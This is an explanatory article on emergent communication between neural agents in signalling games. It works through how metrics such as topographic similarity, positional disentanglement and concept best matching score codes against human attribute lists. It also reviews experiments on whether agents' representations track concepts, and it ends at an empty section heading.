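# Whether learned communication systems encode human-defined attributes or patterns of their own

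## Signalling games, attributes and what "encoding" can mean

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence in which software agents, usually small neural networks, develop a code because they need one to solve a task together. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that the symbols have no meaning when a simulation begins and acquire one only through play. Training produces a mapping from inputs to messages, which is called an emergent language. Researchers who want to know what such a language is about usually compare it with properties that people use to describe objects, such as colour, shape and size. They disagree about what that comparison shows, partly because "the message encodes colour" can mean several things.

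### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the standard task in 1969 to explain how arbitrary signals can acquire a shared, conventional meaning. A sender sees the state of the world and a receiver does not. The sender picks a signal, the receiver acts on it, and both benefit if the act suits the state. Freeborn (2025) sets out the smallest case in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, with two equally likely states, two messages, two acts, and a payoff of 1 for the right act and 0 for the wrong one. Two arrangements work perfectly and have equal payoffs. Message 0 can go with state 0 and message 1 with state 1, or the other way round.

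In the neural version, both players are networks. The sender turns an input, which may be a photograph or a list of properties, into a message, typically a short string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver turns the message into a choice. An early example is the game in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), which used photographs of 463 everyday concepts such as cats, apples and cars. Each round showed both networks two pictures and identified the target only to the sender. The sender emitted a single symbol, the receiver chose a picture, and both received a reward of 1 if the choice was correct and 0 otherwise. After training, the receiver almost always chose the target.

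Over many thousands of such rounds, a training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights of both networks to favour choices that earned reward. Choosing a discrete symbol blocks the usual error signal from passing back from the receiver to the sender. To get around this, almost all the studies that Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) review in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* use either REINFORCE, which makes a symbol more probable when reward followed it, or the Gumbel-softmax trick, which computes the error signal as if the choice were a smooth blend of symbols.

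The picture-pointing task is a discrimination game, in which the receiver picks the target from a set of candidates. The wrong candidates are called distractors. Many papers, including the survey by Bailey and colleagues, call this a referential game. In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates and must rebuild the target from the message alone. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) defines the two games by their losses, the quantities that training minimizes. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the receiver's output and the true input. The discrimination loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the right candidate.

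A message in a reconstruction game has to carry everything that matters about the input, while a message in a discrimination game only has to separate the target from the other candidates. If the candidates are a dark picture and a bright one, brightness is enough. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) distinguishes games in which the sender sees the candidates from games in which it sees only the target. A sender that sees the candidates can name just the difference, while one that sees only the target has to send something that will usually help. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that, if the receiver can compute any function, inputs that share a message in every optimal reconstruction code are on average closer together than random pairs. This is not guaranteed for optimal discrimination codes, which can give the same message to unrelated inputs.

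### Objects as lists of attributes

An attribute is a property people use to describe objects, such as colour, and a value is one setting of it, such as red. In an attribute-value world, every object is a list with one value for each attribute. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used four colours, four styles and four shapes, giving 64 objects. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, used two to four attributes with four to 100 values each. A world of *a* attributes with *v* values each has *v* to the power *a* objects, so two attributes with 100 values each give 10,000.

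Chaabouni and colleagues chose this world because it is one of the simplest in which a message must refer to a combination of things, and because the results are easier to interpret. They chose reconstruction over discrimination for a similar reason, since earlier work had found that languages from discrimination games change with the number and distribution of distractors. This world also lets a researcher hold back some combinations, for example by training the agents on blue triangles and red circles and then testing them on blue circles. Most importantly, the researcher knows exactly which values each message should convey.

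The researcher chooses the list of attributes, though, and the agents may never see it. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) examines games with two kinds of input. In one game, the sender receives a vector that lists the attribute values. In the other, it receives pixels, which a program draws from underlying concepts such as "red square". With pixels, the list of attributes exists only inside the drawing program. Any pressure on the agents to divide up the pictures the same way has to come from the reward, the selection of images or the design of the networks.

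### Three meanings of "the message encodes colour"

In the weakest sense, a message encodes colour if someone who has seen enough examples can recover the colour from the message. Testing this takes only a record of inputs and messages. One can measure the statistical dependence between message and colour, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts colour from the message. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, use the term positive signalling for any dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does. Even a code that gave every object its own serial number would pass this test for colour, shape and every other property of those objects, including properties that nobody has named. Kottur and colleagues found a code close to this when they gave each agent 64 symbols. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions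 and sent pairs of symbols specific to each object. Its partner did almost perfectly on the training objects but got 25.6% right on new ones.

A stronger claim is that one symbol stands for colour. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, define a language as naïvely compositional if each symbol refers to exactly one element of the input, whatever other symbols accompany it. Testing for this requires checking whether each symbol or position tracks a single attribute regardless of the rest of the message, which a probe that reads the whole message cannot establish.

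The remaining claim is that the receiver's choice depends on colour. To test this, the experimenter has to intervene by changing the message or the candidates and checking whether the receiver acts differently, because no record of the sender's behaviour can establish it. Lowe and colleagues call an effect of messages on the receiver's behaviour positive listening, and they showed that it can be missing where positive signalling is present. They trained agents on simple payoff games with a communication channel, and found that the messages gave information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent.

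That failure is unlikely in a plain signalling game, where the receiver has only the message to identify the target, and Lowe and colleagues accept task success as adequate evidence of communication there. But success shows only that the receiver uses the message, not that it uses a particular attribute such as colour. If every distractor differs from the target in shape, a receiver can ignore colour and still win every round.

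Even when a sender's symbols line up neatly with attributes, the receiver may not interpret them that way. Freeborn considers a case with four states, a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit, in which one signal gives the garment and another gives the colour. In the conventional model, the receiver learns a separate response to each *pair* of signals. Suppose the signal for red is then replaced with one the receiver has never met. A receiver that understood the parts would still know whether to expect a dress or a suit, and the average information in a message would fall from two bits to one and a half. In the conventional model it falls to one, because the receiver has learned four unrelated labels and cannot use the familiar garment signal when the colour signal is unfamiliar. Freeborn fixes this by letting the receiver learn from each signal separately, which reduces the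 loss to the expected half bit.

Neural receivers can fall in between. Chaabouni and colleagues took one trained pair whose messages had three positions, and shuffled symbols between messages in every position but one. With only the third position intact, the receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time and the second 1%. This is good evidence that the receiver reads the third position mostly as the first attribute. Probing the sender's messages could not have provided that evidence.

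### Four objects and two symbols

A small example shows how these meanings differ. Each object has one of two colours, red (index 0) or blue (index 1), and one of two shapes, circle (index 0) or square (index 1). A message has two positions, each holding a 0 or a 1, so there are four messages for four objects. The first object can take any of the four messages, the next any of the remaining three, and so on, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one codes. All 24 give perfect accuracy in either game if the receiver has learned the code.

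The reward therefore cannot choose among them. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, make the point general by splitting the loss of a reconstruction game into two terms:

loss = H(X | M) + E[ D(ρ\* ‖ ρ) ]

Here X is the object and M the message. The first term, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known. The second is the average gap between ρ\*, the best possible decoder of the sender's code, and ρ, the actual receiver. The first term is zero for all 24 codes. If some codes are easier to learn than others, the second term can differ between them while the receiver is learning, but it reaches zero for every code once the receiver matches ρ\*, and then neither term distinguishes the codes.

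Only 8 of the 24 one-to-one codes give each attribute its own position. A one-to-one code uses all four messages, so each position must hold a 0 for two of the objects and a 1 for the other two. There are only three ways to split four objects into two pairs: by colour, by shape, or with the red circle and blue square on one side and the red square and blue circle on the other. A code needs a different split for each position. That makes six ordered choices, each with four ways of assigning the 0s and 1s, for a total of 24 codes. Two of the six choices use colour and shape, which gives the 8 codes. In the other 16, one position uses the third split.

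In one of those 16, called the *match code* here, the first symbol marks whether colour and shape have the same index (0 if they do, 1 if they do not), and the second symbol gives the shape.

| Object | Colour index | Shape index | One position per attribute | Match code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 00 | 00 |
| Red square | 0 | 1 | 01 | 11 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 11 | 01 |

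The match code carries both attributes in full. The second symbol gives the shape, and the two symbols together give the colour. If the first symbol is 0, the colour has the same index as the shape, and otherwise it has the other index. The first symbol alone gives no information about either attribute. A 0 leaves the red circle and the blue square, so red and blue remain equally likely, and so do circle and square. Because no single symbol stands for colour, the code gets lower scores on measures based on the attribute list. Changing the second symbol would change the decoded colour as well as the shape.

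Whether the match code seems perverse depends on how the objects are first described. If they are listed by "match" and "shape" instead of colour and shape, the match code has one position per attribute and the colour-and-shape code becomes the mixed one. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) call properties computed from the basic attributes "hyperattributes". They found one in trained agents. Some messages conveyed that both shapes in a picture were filled without conveying which was the square and which the circle. The example is modest, since the agents in that condition chose the right picture in under a quarter of their games.

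The published language most similar to the match code is one that Kharitonov and Baroni wrote by hand. It has two attributes with 31 values each, and its two symbols are the difference and the sum of the attribute values, modulo 31. Either symbol alone leaves every value of both attributes possible. (With only two values the sum and the difference coincide, which is why the match code pairs one mixed symbol with a plain one.) They trained fresh receivers on this language and on a plain one with a position for each attribute, then tested them on unseen combinations. One type of receiver scored 97% with the plain language and 8% with the mixed one when it had to recover the original attributes. When it had to recover the difference and the sum instead, it scored 97% with the mixed language and 6% with the plain one. So a mixed code can make receivers worse at handling unseen combinations, but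 this depends on how well the code fits the task. The effect doesn't show up in the four-object world, because the agents there have seen every combination.

Mixed codes also become far more numerous as the numbers of colours, shapes and symbols grow. With three colours, three shapes and three symbols to choose from in each of two positions, there are 362,880 one-to-one codes, of which 72 give each attribute its own position. These counts don't predict how often training will produce each kind of code, because training does not pick codes uniformly at random.

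Researchers disagree about what training does produce, and there are three main views. The first is that agents settle on whatever latent pattern in the input earns the reward, whether or not it matches an attribute people have named. The second is that human attributes do appear, provided the task and the agents' limits leave no easier way to succeed. The third is that a human list of attributes is the wrong standard because it reflects what Kharitonov and Baroni call "our human-centric bias".

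## Scoring a language against a list of attributes

Supporters of all three views rely on much the same evidence. A researcher records which message the sender produces for each input, describes each input by its values on a list of attributes, and computes a score that is high when messages and attributes correspond. Several such scores are in common use, and *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) reports five of them for the same agents. The scores measure different things, so a language can do well on one and badly on another.

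The world of four objects and two symbols is small enough to work out every score by hand. The calculations below compare two codes. In the plain code, the first symbol encodes colour and the second encodes shape. In the match code, the first symbol encodes only whether the colour and shape indices agree, and the second encodes shape.

### Distances between messages

Brighton and Kirby (2006), in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution*, introduced the most widely used measure, topographic similarity. The idea is that similar objects should get similar messages. For every pair of objects, one counts the attributes on which they differ. One then counts the edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions of a symbol) that turn one message into the other, and correlates the ranks of the two lists:

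topographic similarity = rank correlation, over all pairs of objects, between the distance of the objects and the distance of their messages

Four objects make six pairs. In the plain code, the two pairs that differ in both colour and shape have messages two edits apart, and the other four pairs have messages one edit apart, so the correlation is 1. In the match code, the red circle (00) and the red square (11) are two edits apart although they differ only in shape, and so are the blue circle (10) and the blue square (01). The red circle and the blue square share neither attribute, yet their messages are only one edit apart. The correlation for this code is −0.5.

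Even the sign of the match code's score depends on whether the calculation includes pairs of the same object. If each object occurs many times in the record, including these pairs raises the score to +0.5, because the distance is zero both between the objects and between their messages. The plain code's score stays at 1. Chaabouni and colleagues also found that topographic similarity tends to fall as the channel gets larger, although a measure of structure should not depend much on the number of messages available. The score also does not identify which symbol, if any, stands for colour.

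### One symbol for one attribute

Chaabouni and colleagues proposed positional disentanglement to test more directly whether each position in a message tracks a single attribute. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about a symbol *s* before one sees it, in bits. The mutual information I(s; a) is the amount by which knowing *s* reduces the uncertainty about an attribute *a*. For each position, let a₁ be the attribute about which the symbol is most informative and a₂ the runner-up. Then:

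positional disentanglement = average over positions of [ I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂) ] / H(s)

Both positions of the plain code contribute 1, so its score is 1. In the match code, the first symbol alone gives no information about colour or shape and contributes 0, while the second contributes 1, so the average is 0.5. No one-to-one code can score lower in this world, because it must use two different ways of splitting the objects into pairs, and only one of the three possible ways mixes colour with shape.

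The floor disappears when each attribute has more values. Kharitonov and Baroni's handwritten sum-and-difference language has a positional disentanglement of 0, although its two symbols together identify each of the 961 objects.

A language can also have a consistent structure that doesn't depend on position, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats". Chaabouni and colleagues therefore added bag-of-symbols disentanglement. It uses the same formula as positional disentanglement, but replaces the symbol at each position with the number of times each vocabulary symbol occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary. A miniature language they wrote, in which a symbol means the same thing in any position, scored 1 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 0.43 on positional disentanglement. Another, with fixed positions, scored 0.42 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 1 on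 positional disentanglement.

In the four-object world, bag-of-symbols disentanglement ranks the two codes in the wrong order. The plain code uses 0 and 1 in both positions, so a message with one of each could mean a red square or a blue circle. The symbol counts are equally informative about colour and shape, and the score is 0. In the match code, every red object has two equal symbols and every blue object has two different ones, so the counts determine the colour and the score is one third. If each position has its own symbols, say A or B in the first and C or D in the second, the plain code scores 1 and the match code scores 0.5. The remaining calculations use these separate symbols.

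Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, introduced context independence, which looks for a symbol that goes with a concept regardless of the rest of the message. They borrowed a method from machine translation, IBM model 1, to estimate how likely each symbol *v* is given a concept *c*, and the reverse. For each concept they took the symbol v\* that points to it most strongly:

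context independence = average over concepts of p(v\* | c) × p(c | v\*)

The plain code scores 1. In the match code, "circle" and "square" each have a perfect symbol and contribute 1. The best symbol for "red" occurs with half the red objects, and half its uses are for red objects, so "red" contributes ½ × ½ = ¼, as does "blue". The match code's score is the average of these four values, 0.625.

In one language that Bogin and colleagues' agents developed, the symbol 8 always meant blue, but the agents used 9 for three blue objects. The score is the product of the two probabilities, so a mismatch in either direction lowers it, and this language scored 0.74.

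### Concept best matching

Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, designed a score that also produces a dictionary. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the symbols on one side of a graph and the human concepts on the other.
2. Give each symbol–concept pair a weight, the number of times the sender used that symbol when the target's description included that concept.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total weight. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, does this efficiently.
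4. Divide the total by the largest possible number of matches. For each example, this is the number of symbols in the message or of concepts in the description, whichever is larger.

With one example of each object, the match code gives these weights:

| Symbol | Red | Blue | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (indices agree) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (indices differ) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
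| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The best pairing matches C with circle and D with square, for 4 points, and A and B with the two colours, for 2 more. The four examples have two symbols each, or 8 in total, so the score is 6/8 = 0.75. The plain code scores 8/8 = 1.

The resulting dictionary translates A as "red", although the sender uses A just as often for blue objects. Swapping the translations of A and B would give the same total. The score also depends on vocabulary size. If both positions used the same two symbols, two of the four concepts would have no matching symbol, and even the plain code would score less than 1.

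Carmeli and colleagues also report how often a symbol goes with several concepts, how many symbols are left over, and how many concepts have no symbol. These rates help explain a low score. In one of their games, where each message was a single word for a single concept, concept best matching was 0.73 and topographic similarity only 0.07. Any two different one-word messages are one edit apart, so message distances have little variation that could correlate with anything.

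### Whole messages and probes

In both the plain code and the match code, the message identifies the object, so the mutual information between messages and the pair of attributes is 2 bits, the maximum. Mutual information shows only whether someone could recover the attributes from the message, which is the weakest sense of "encode". It is the same for all 24 one-to-one codes, so it cannot distinguish between them.

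Raw mutual information has a technical problem as well. If a sender uses a new message every time, each message in the record is paired with exactly one object description, so the messages look perfectly informative. Vinh, Epps and Bailey introduced a correction in 2009 for comparing clusterings, and Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, applied it to emergent languages. With M for messages, C for concepts and E for the mutual information expected if the messages were paired with the concepts at random:

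adjusted mutual information = [ I(M; C) − E ] / [ max(H(M), H(C)) − E ]

Both codes score 1 as long as objects occur more than once in the record. If each object occurs only once, random pairing also gives 2 bits, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The correction makes the score penalize synonyms heavily. Mu and Goodman's agents picked out single objects with 97% accuracy, but their adjusted mutual information was 0.04 because the sender used many different messages for the same concept. The score alone cannot distinguish synonyms from messages that describe details of the individual pictures. Scoring each direction separately is more informative. *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022) reports effectiveness, the information a message carries about the concept, alongside consistency. Those languages departed from a one-to-one code because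 several messages shared a concept, not because messages were ambiguous.

Another way to test whether the attributes can be recovered from the messages is to train a probe on some of the messages and test it on the rest. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, describes a similar method, in which researchers trained a network on messages to predict what the agents would do.

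The result depends on the kind of classifier. A linear probe adds up one contribution per symbol and compares the total with a threshold. For the match code, it would have to put 00 and 11 (red) and 01 and 10 (blue) on opposite sides of the threshold. This is impossible because the totals for 00 and 11 add up to the same amount as the totals for 01 and 10. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four objects correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can check whether the symbols are equal and gets all four right. For the plain code, both probes classify all four objects correctly.

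A stricter test holds back some combinations of attributes from training. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, trained a network on messages for 80% of the colour–shape combinations and tested it on the other 20%. A lookup table would fail this test, but so would a probe that cannot work out the code's rule from the examples. Failure therefore does not prove that the attributes are missing from the messages.

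### Low scores for codes that carry every attribute

The match code illustrates the first kind of error because it gets a negative topographic similarity and the lowest possible positional disentanglement. Korbak and colleagues found the same problem when they scored nine hand-written codes with seven measures. Six of the codes were structured but did not simply combine independent symbols. One used a negation sign, so that "not box" meant "circle", and another was a version of the sum-and-difference language. Most of the measures gave low scores to most of these six codes, as they did to the random codes.

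Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, compared such scores with how quickly networks learn a code. One of the paper's transformations replaces each symbol with the running total of the symbols so far, modulo the vocabulary size. Applied to a two-symbol code for shape and then colour, it produces the match code with its positions swapped. In Perkins's experiments, which used five attributes and 20-symbol messages, the transformed code scored low on the standard measures, but a two-layer recurrent network learned it much faster than a random code. The network took 4.6 times as long to learn the transformed code as the plain one, and more than 20 times as long to learn the random one.

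People can understand a code that scores low. In another of Perkins's codes, the value of the last attribute determined the order of the words, somewhat like French, where some adjectives go before the noun and others after it. This code also scored low on the standard measures, but people who learned a version with abbreviated English words got about 70% of unseen combinations right.

The obvious remedy is a more flexible measure. Tree reconstruction error, which Andreas proposed in 2019, gives each attribute value a vector and fits a rule for combining the vectors:

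tree reconstruction error = average distance between each message and the closest reconstruction that the fitted vectors and rule can produce

In Korbak and colleagues' comparison, this measure with a linear rule was the only one that rated all six structured codes highly. The linear rule still could not reproduce the first symbol of the match code, for the same reason that a linear probe cannot recover colour from it. When they used a small neural network as the rule, even the random codes had a low error, because a rule flexible enough to fit any mixture of attributes can also fit codes with no structure.

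Listing the objects by "match" and "shape" would also remove the error. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases* with an equivalent of the match code. They also trained receivers to output scrambled labels, each mixing colour and shape. The resulting languages had one symbol per scrambled label and looked unstructured when scored against colour and shape.

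### Fair scores without the attribute

The opposite error is to credit a language with an attribute it does not convey. Suppose a sender tosses a coin to choose its first symbol and uses the second for shape, so nobody can recover colour from its messages. The table compares this code with the other two. It assumes a long record in which all four objects are equally common and the two positions use different symbols. Topographic similarity is calculated only over pairs of different objects.

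| Measure | Sense of "encode" | Plain code | Match code | Coin toss and shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with colour and shape | Recoverable | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Adjusted mutual information | Recoverable | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nonlinear probe for colour | Recoverable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Linear probe for colour | Recoverable by a simple rule | 100% | At most 75% | 50% |
| Topographic similarity | One symbol per attribute, indirectly | 1 | −0.5 | 0.34 |
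| Positional disentanglement | One symbol per attribute | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | One symbol per attribute | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Context independence | One symbol per attribute | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Concept best matching | One symbol per attribute | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Four of the measures do not distinguish a code that carries all of the colour information from one that carries none, because they assess each symbol separately and the match code's first symbol looks like a coin toss on its own. Topographic similarity even gives the coin toss a higher score. None of the measures tests whether the receiver's choice depends on colour, the third sense of "encode", because none involves the receiver that the sender trained with.

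Correlated attributes cause the same error in a less obvious way. Suppose 80% of circles are red, 80% of squares are blue, and the sender conveys only shape. A probe will predict colour with 80% accuracy, and the shape symbol will carry 0.28 bits of information about colour. If the researcher's list contains colour but not shape, the symbol for circles will look like a slightly unreliable word for red.

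### Controls

The simplest protection is a dataset in which every combination of attribute values is equally common. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, used dSprites, a set of images generated from chosen values of position, orientation, scale and shape. They kept only the heart shape because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, which would make its orientation label ambiguous.

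However, holding out combinations of values for testing can reintroduce correlations between attributes. Denamganaï and Walker marked half the values of each attribute and reserved every object with two or more marked values for testing. In the two-attribute version, this leaves 48 of 64 objects for training. None of the 48 has marked values on both attributes, so each attribute gives about a quarter of a bit of information about the other. Scores computed on the training objects need to allow for this. Balancing the listed attributes also doesn't remove correlations with unlisted properties, such as brightness when the red objects happen to be lighter.

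Repeatedly shuffling the recorded messages among the objects at random, and recomputing the score each time, shows what score to expect by chance. In the four-object world, 8 of the 24 possible assignments give each attribute its own position, so a random assignment has a one in three chance of a perfect score. Shuffled codes average 0.67 on positional disentanglement and 0.83 on concept best matching, both higher than the match code. With three colours and three shapes, the chance of a perfect score falls to one in 5,040. For topographic similarity, Kuciński and colleagues calculated that a random one-to-one code with two-symbol messages and a five-symbol alphabet scores up to 0.2 on average.

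The baseline should be as consistent as the language under test. Bogin and colleagues measured context independence of 0.01 to 0.03 for a sender that chose symbols at random every time, but 0.09 to 0.17 for one that gave each task a fixed random message. If a trained sender is compared only with the first, a higher score might reflect consistency rather than structure.

When colour and shape are correlated, an ordinary shuffle can't isolate colour, because it breaks the link between messages and shape as well as the link to colour. To test for colour, one can shuffle messages only among objects of the same shape. A link to colour that exists only because of shape survives this shuffle, so only a score above the new baseline is evidence of a further link to colour. Feeding shuffled messages to the trained receiver, as Chaabouni and colleagues did, is a separate test of what the receiver uses.

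A sender can send useful messages without having learned to communicate. *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017) raises the possibility that the sender keeps its initial arbitrary code and only the receiver learns. Bogin and colleagues tested a version of this with a speaker that had practised the tasks alone but had no training in communication, and the listener still learned to complete 96% of the simplest tasks. Attributes may be recoverable from such messages simply because networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. Scoring an untrained sender on the same inputs shows how much of the final score is due to training.

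The number of comparisons also matters. One of Carmeli and colleagues' datasets has 50 concepts, and one of the channels they used allows 64 words, which makes 3,200 word–concept pairs. Testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would make about 160 appear linked even if no word had any meaning. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.000016. Methods that search for the best pairing also need to account for the number of pairings they try, and they can do so by repeating the whole search on each shuffled record.

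Chaabouni and colleagues checked in 141 settings whether any of three scores correlated with accuracy on unseen combinations, using a 1% significance threshold. Four settings showed a correlation on at least one score, which is about as many as chance alone would produce if the tests were independent.

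## The view that agents settle on patterns of their own

All of these scores are computed from the messages. The best-known evidence that agents follow latent patterns of their own comes instead from the vectors their networks compute for each picture. This evidence dates from 2018 and began as a check on a more hopeful result.

### Hopes for a vocabulary of concepts

Lazaridou and colleagues trained their agents on photographs of 463 concepts to find out whether the symbols would stand for kinds of object or for low-level visual properties. Psychologists had already sorted the concepts into 20 broad categories, such as weapon and mammal. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then measured purity, the share of concepts that belong to the majority category of their group.

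The answer depended on the sender's design. An "informed" sender, designed to compare the two pictures feature by feature, used between 10 and 58 symbols. Its purity was 32% to 46%, which was 17 to 27 percentage points higher than random assignment would give. An "agnostic" sender, a generic network, used only two symbols even when it had 100 available, and won 99% of its games. Its purity was about 20%, about 15 points above chance, and the two symbols seemed to divide living from non-living things.

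They then showed the two agents different photographs of the same two concepts, so the sender might see a Chihuahua where the receiver saw a Boston terrier, and details of a particular photograph were no longer useful. For the informed sender with 100 symbols, purity rose from 41% to 45%, and they concluded that the symbols captured general conceptual properties. The rise only weakly supports this conclusion, because the margin over chance fell from 23 to 21 points.

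Kottur and colleagues used objects that were only lists of a colour, a style and a shape, so their agents had no pixels to exploit. One agent had to find out two of the three attributes of an object that only the other agent could see, and it could ask two questions. In one version, the asking agent had three symbols, enough for one per attribute, and the answering agent had 12, enough for one per value, but the agents did not use them that way. Instead, the first question told the answering agent which pair of attributes to report. The two answers together picked out one of the 16 possible combinations, and the second answer had no meaning without the first. The agents were perfect on the training objects but got only 38.5% of new objects right.

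The answering agent began using symbols for single values only after Kottur and colleagues limited it to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. After a question about colour, the symbol 1 always meant blue. Accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%. A code with one symbol per value would have earned full reward in the earlier version too.

### Comparing what two networks compute

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both photograph games with the informed sender and the same 463 concepts. The sender and receiver get the same two pictures in the same-image game, and different pictures of the same two concepts in the different-image game. They ran each game 100 times from different random starting weights.

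The agents did not receive raw pixels. A network called VGG, already trained to classify photographs, turned each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each agent then converted this list into a shorter vector of its own. Bouchacourt and Baroni wanted to know how these vectors changed as the agents learned to communicate, but vectors from two networks can't be compared number by number, because the same position may mean different things in each. They therefore borrowed a method from neuroscience, representational similarity analysis:

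1. Give both networks the same set of images and record the vector that each network computes for each image.
2. Within each network, calculate how similar every pair of vectors is. Bouchacourt and Baroni used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.
3. Write the similarities from each network as a list, with the pairs in the same order.
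4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.

A score of 1 means that both networks order the pairs identically, from most to least alike. Three invented images show how two agents can agree with each other and not with their input:

| Pair | Similarity in the input | For the sender | For the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog and second dog | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Second dog and car | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
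| First dog and car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Both agents treat the first dog and the car as the most similar pair and the two dogs as the least similar, so their score with each other is 1. The input has the reverse order, so each agent's score with the input is −1.

Bouchacourt and Baroni applied the method to 4,610 images that the agents had not trained on, which make about 10.6 million pairs. They expected the similarities between images in both agents to move closer to those in the input during training. The last layers of a network like VGG capture what kind of object a picture shows, and the two pictures in a game always showed different kinds, so the agents could have won by preserving the similarities they received. The table gives the average scores at the end of training. A run counted as successful if the agents won at least 80% of validation games.

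| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same images, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, successful agents agreed almost perfectly with each other but only loosely with the input, while the few that failed stayed closer to the input. Agents in this game seem to have had to diverge from the input to communicate. The different-image game doesn't show this trade-off, since its successful agents were slightly closer to the input than the failed ones.

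In the same-image game, pictures of the same concept became less alike. Their average similarity was 1.94 standard deviations above that of a typical pair in the input, but only 0.57 above it for the sender. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 for the sender, while the similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These changes can't be explained by agents keeping the concept of a dog but no longer distinguishing one dog from another because they never have to. That would have made pictures of the same concept more alike.

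These numbers do not fully support Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the representations did not capture conceptual properties at all. The figure of 0.57 is above zero, so two pictures of one concept were still more alike than a typical pair. In the different-image game the figure was 1.07, and pictures from the same broad category, such as mammals or furniture, became more alike than in the input (0.75 against 0.61).

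The input is also an imperfect standard, because it too comes from a network. A score of 0.33 measures disagreement with VGG rather than with people, who were not asked which pictures they found similar. An agent could also get a low score by keeping one human distinction, such as living versus non-living, and discarding everything else.

### Agents that can discuss noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni took agents trained on photographs and, without further training, gave them pairs of random vectors that depicted nothing, drawn from a normal distribution. The table shows how often the best run from each game picked the target. Guessing would give 50%.

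| Trained on | Same images | Different images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different images | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents did nearly as well on noise as on photographs, and those trained on different images did better on noise than on the game they were trained to play. If the agents had learned only names for objects such as dogs and chairs, they should have had no way to describe noise.

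However, the column for different images suggests the opposite. The receiver there never sees the sender's photograph, so comparing accidental details would give it only chance accuracy. To score 72% and 83%, the agents must use some property that photographs of one concept tend to share. That property could be the concept itself or something that often accompanies it, such as a green background.

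Bouchacourt and Baroni also asked whether a symbol described the target alone or how the target differed from the other input. They drew 1,000 noise pairs and gave each pair to the sender twice, with a different member as the target each time. The preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, which they took as a sign that the sender was comparing the two inputs. But almost any successful code would pass this test. If the sender chose the same symbol for both targets, the receiver could only guess. A code that named each input without regard to the other, using 100 names equally often, would also give two random inputs different names 99% of the time. They did not report the more informative test of keeping the target and changing only the other input.

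The symbol counts from the original game are better evidence. If the agnostic sender had given every picture one of two fixed names, both pictures would have had the same name in about half of all pairs. The receiver would have had to guess in those pairs, so the agents could have won at most about 75% of games. They won 99%, so the choice of symbol must have depended on the other picture as well as the target. With ten symbols, the limit for fixed names is about 95%, and the informed sender won every game. Even with different photographs, the agnostic sender won 92% of games with two symbols, so comparative codes are possible for properties that carry over from one photograph to another.

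### Why a crude comparison is enough

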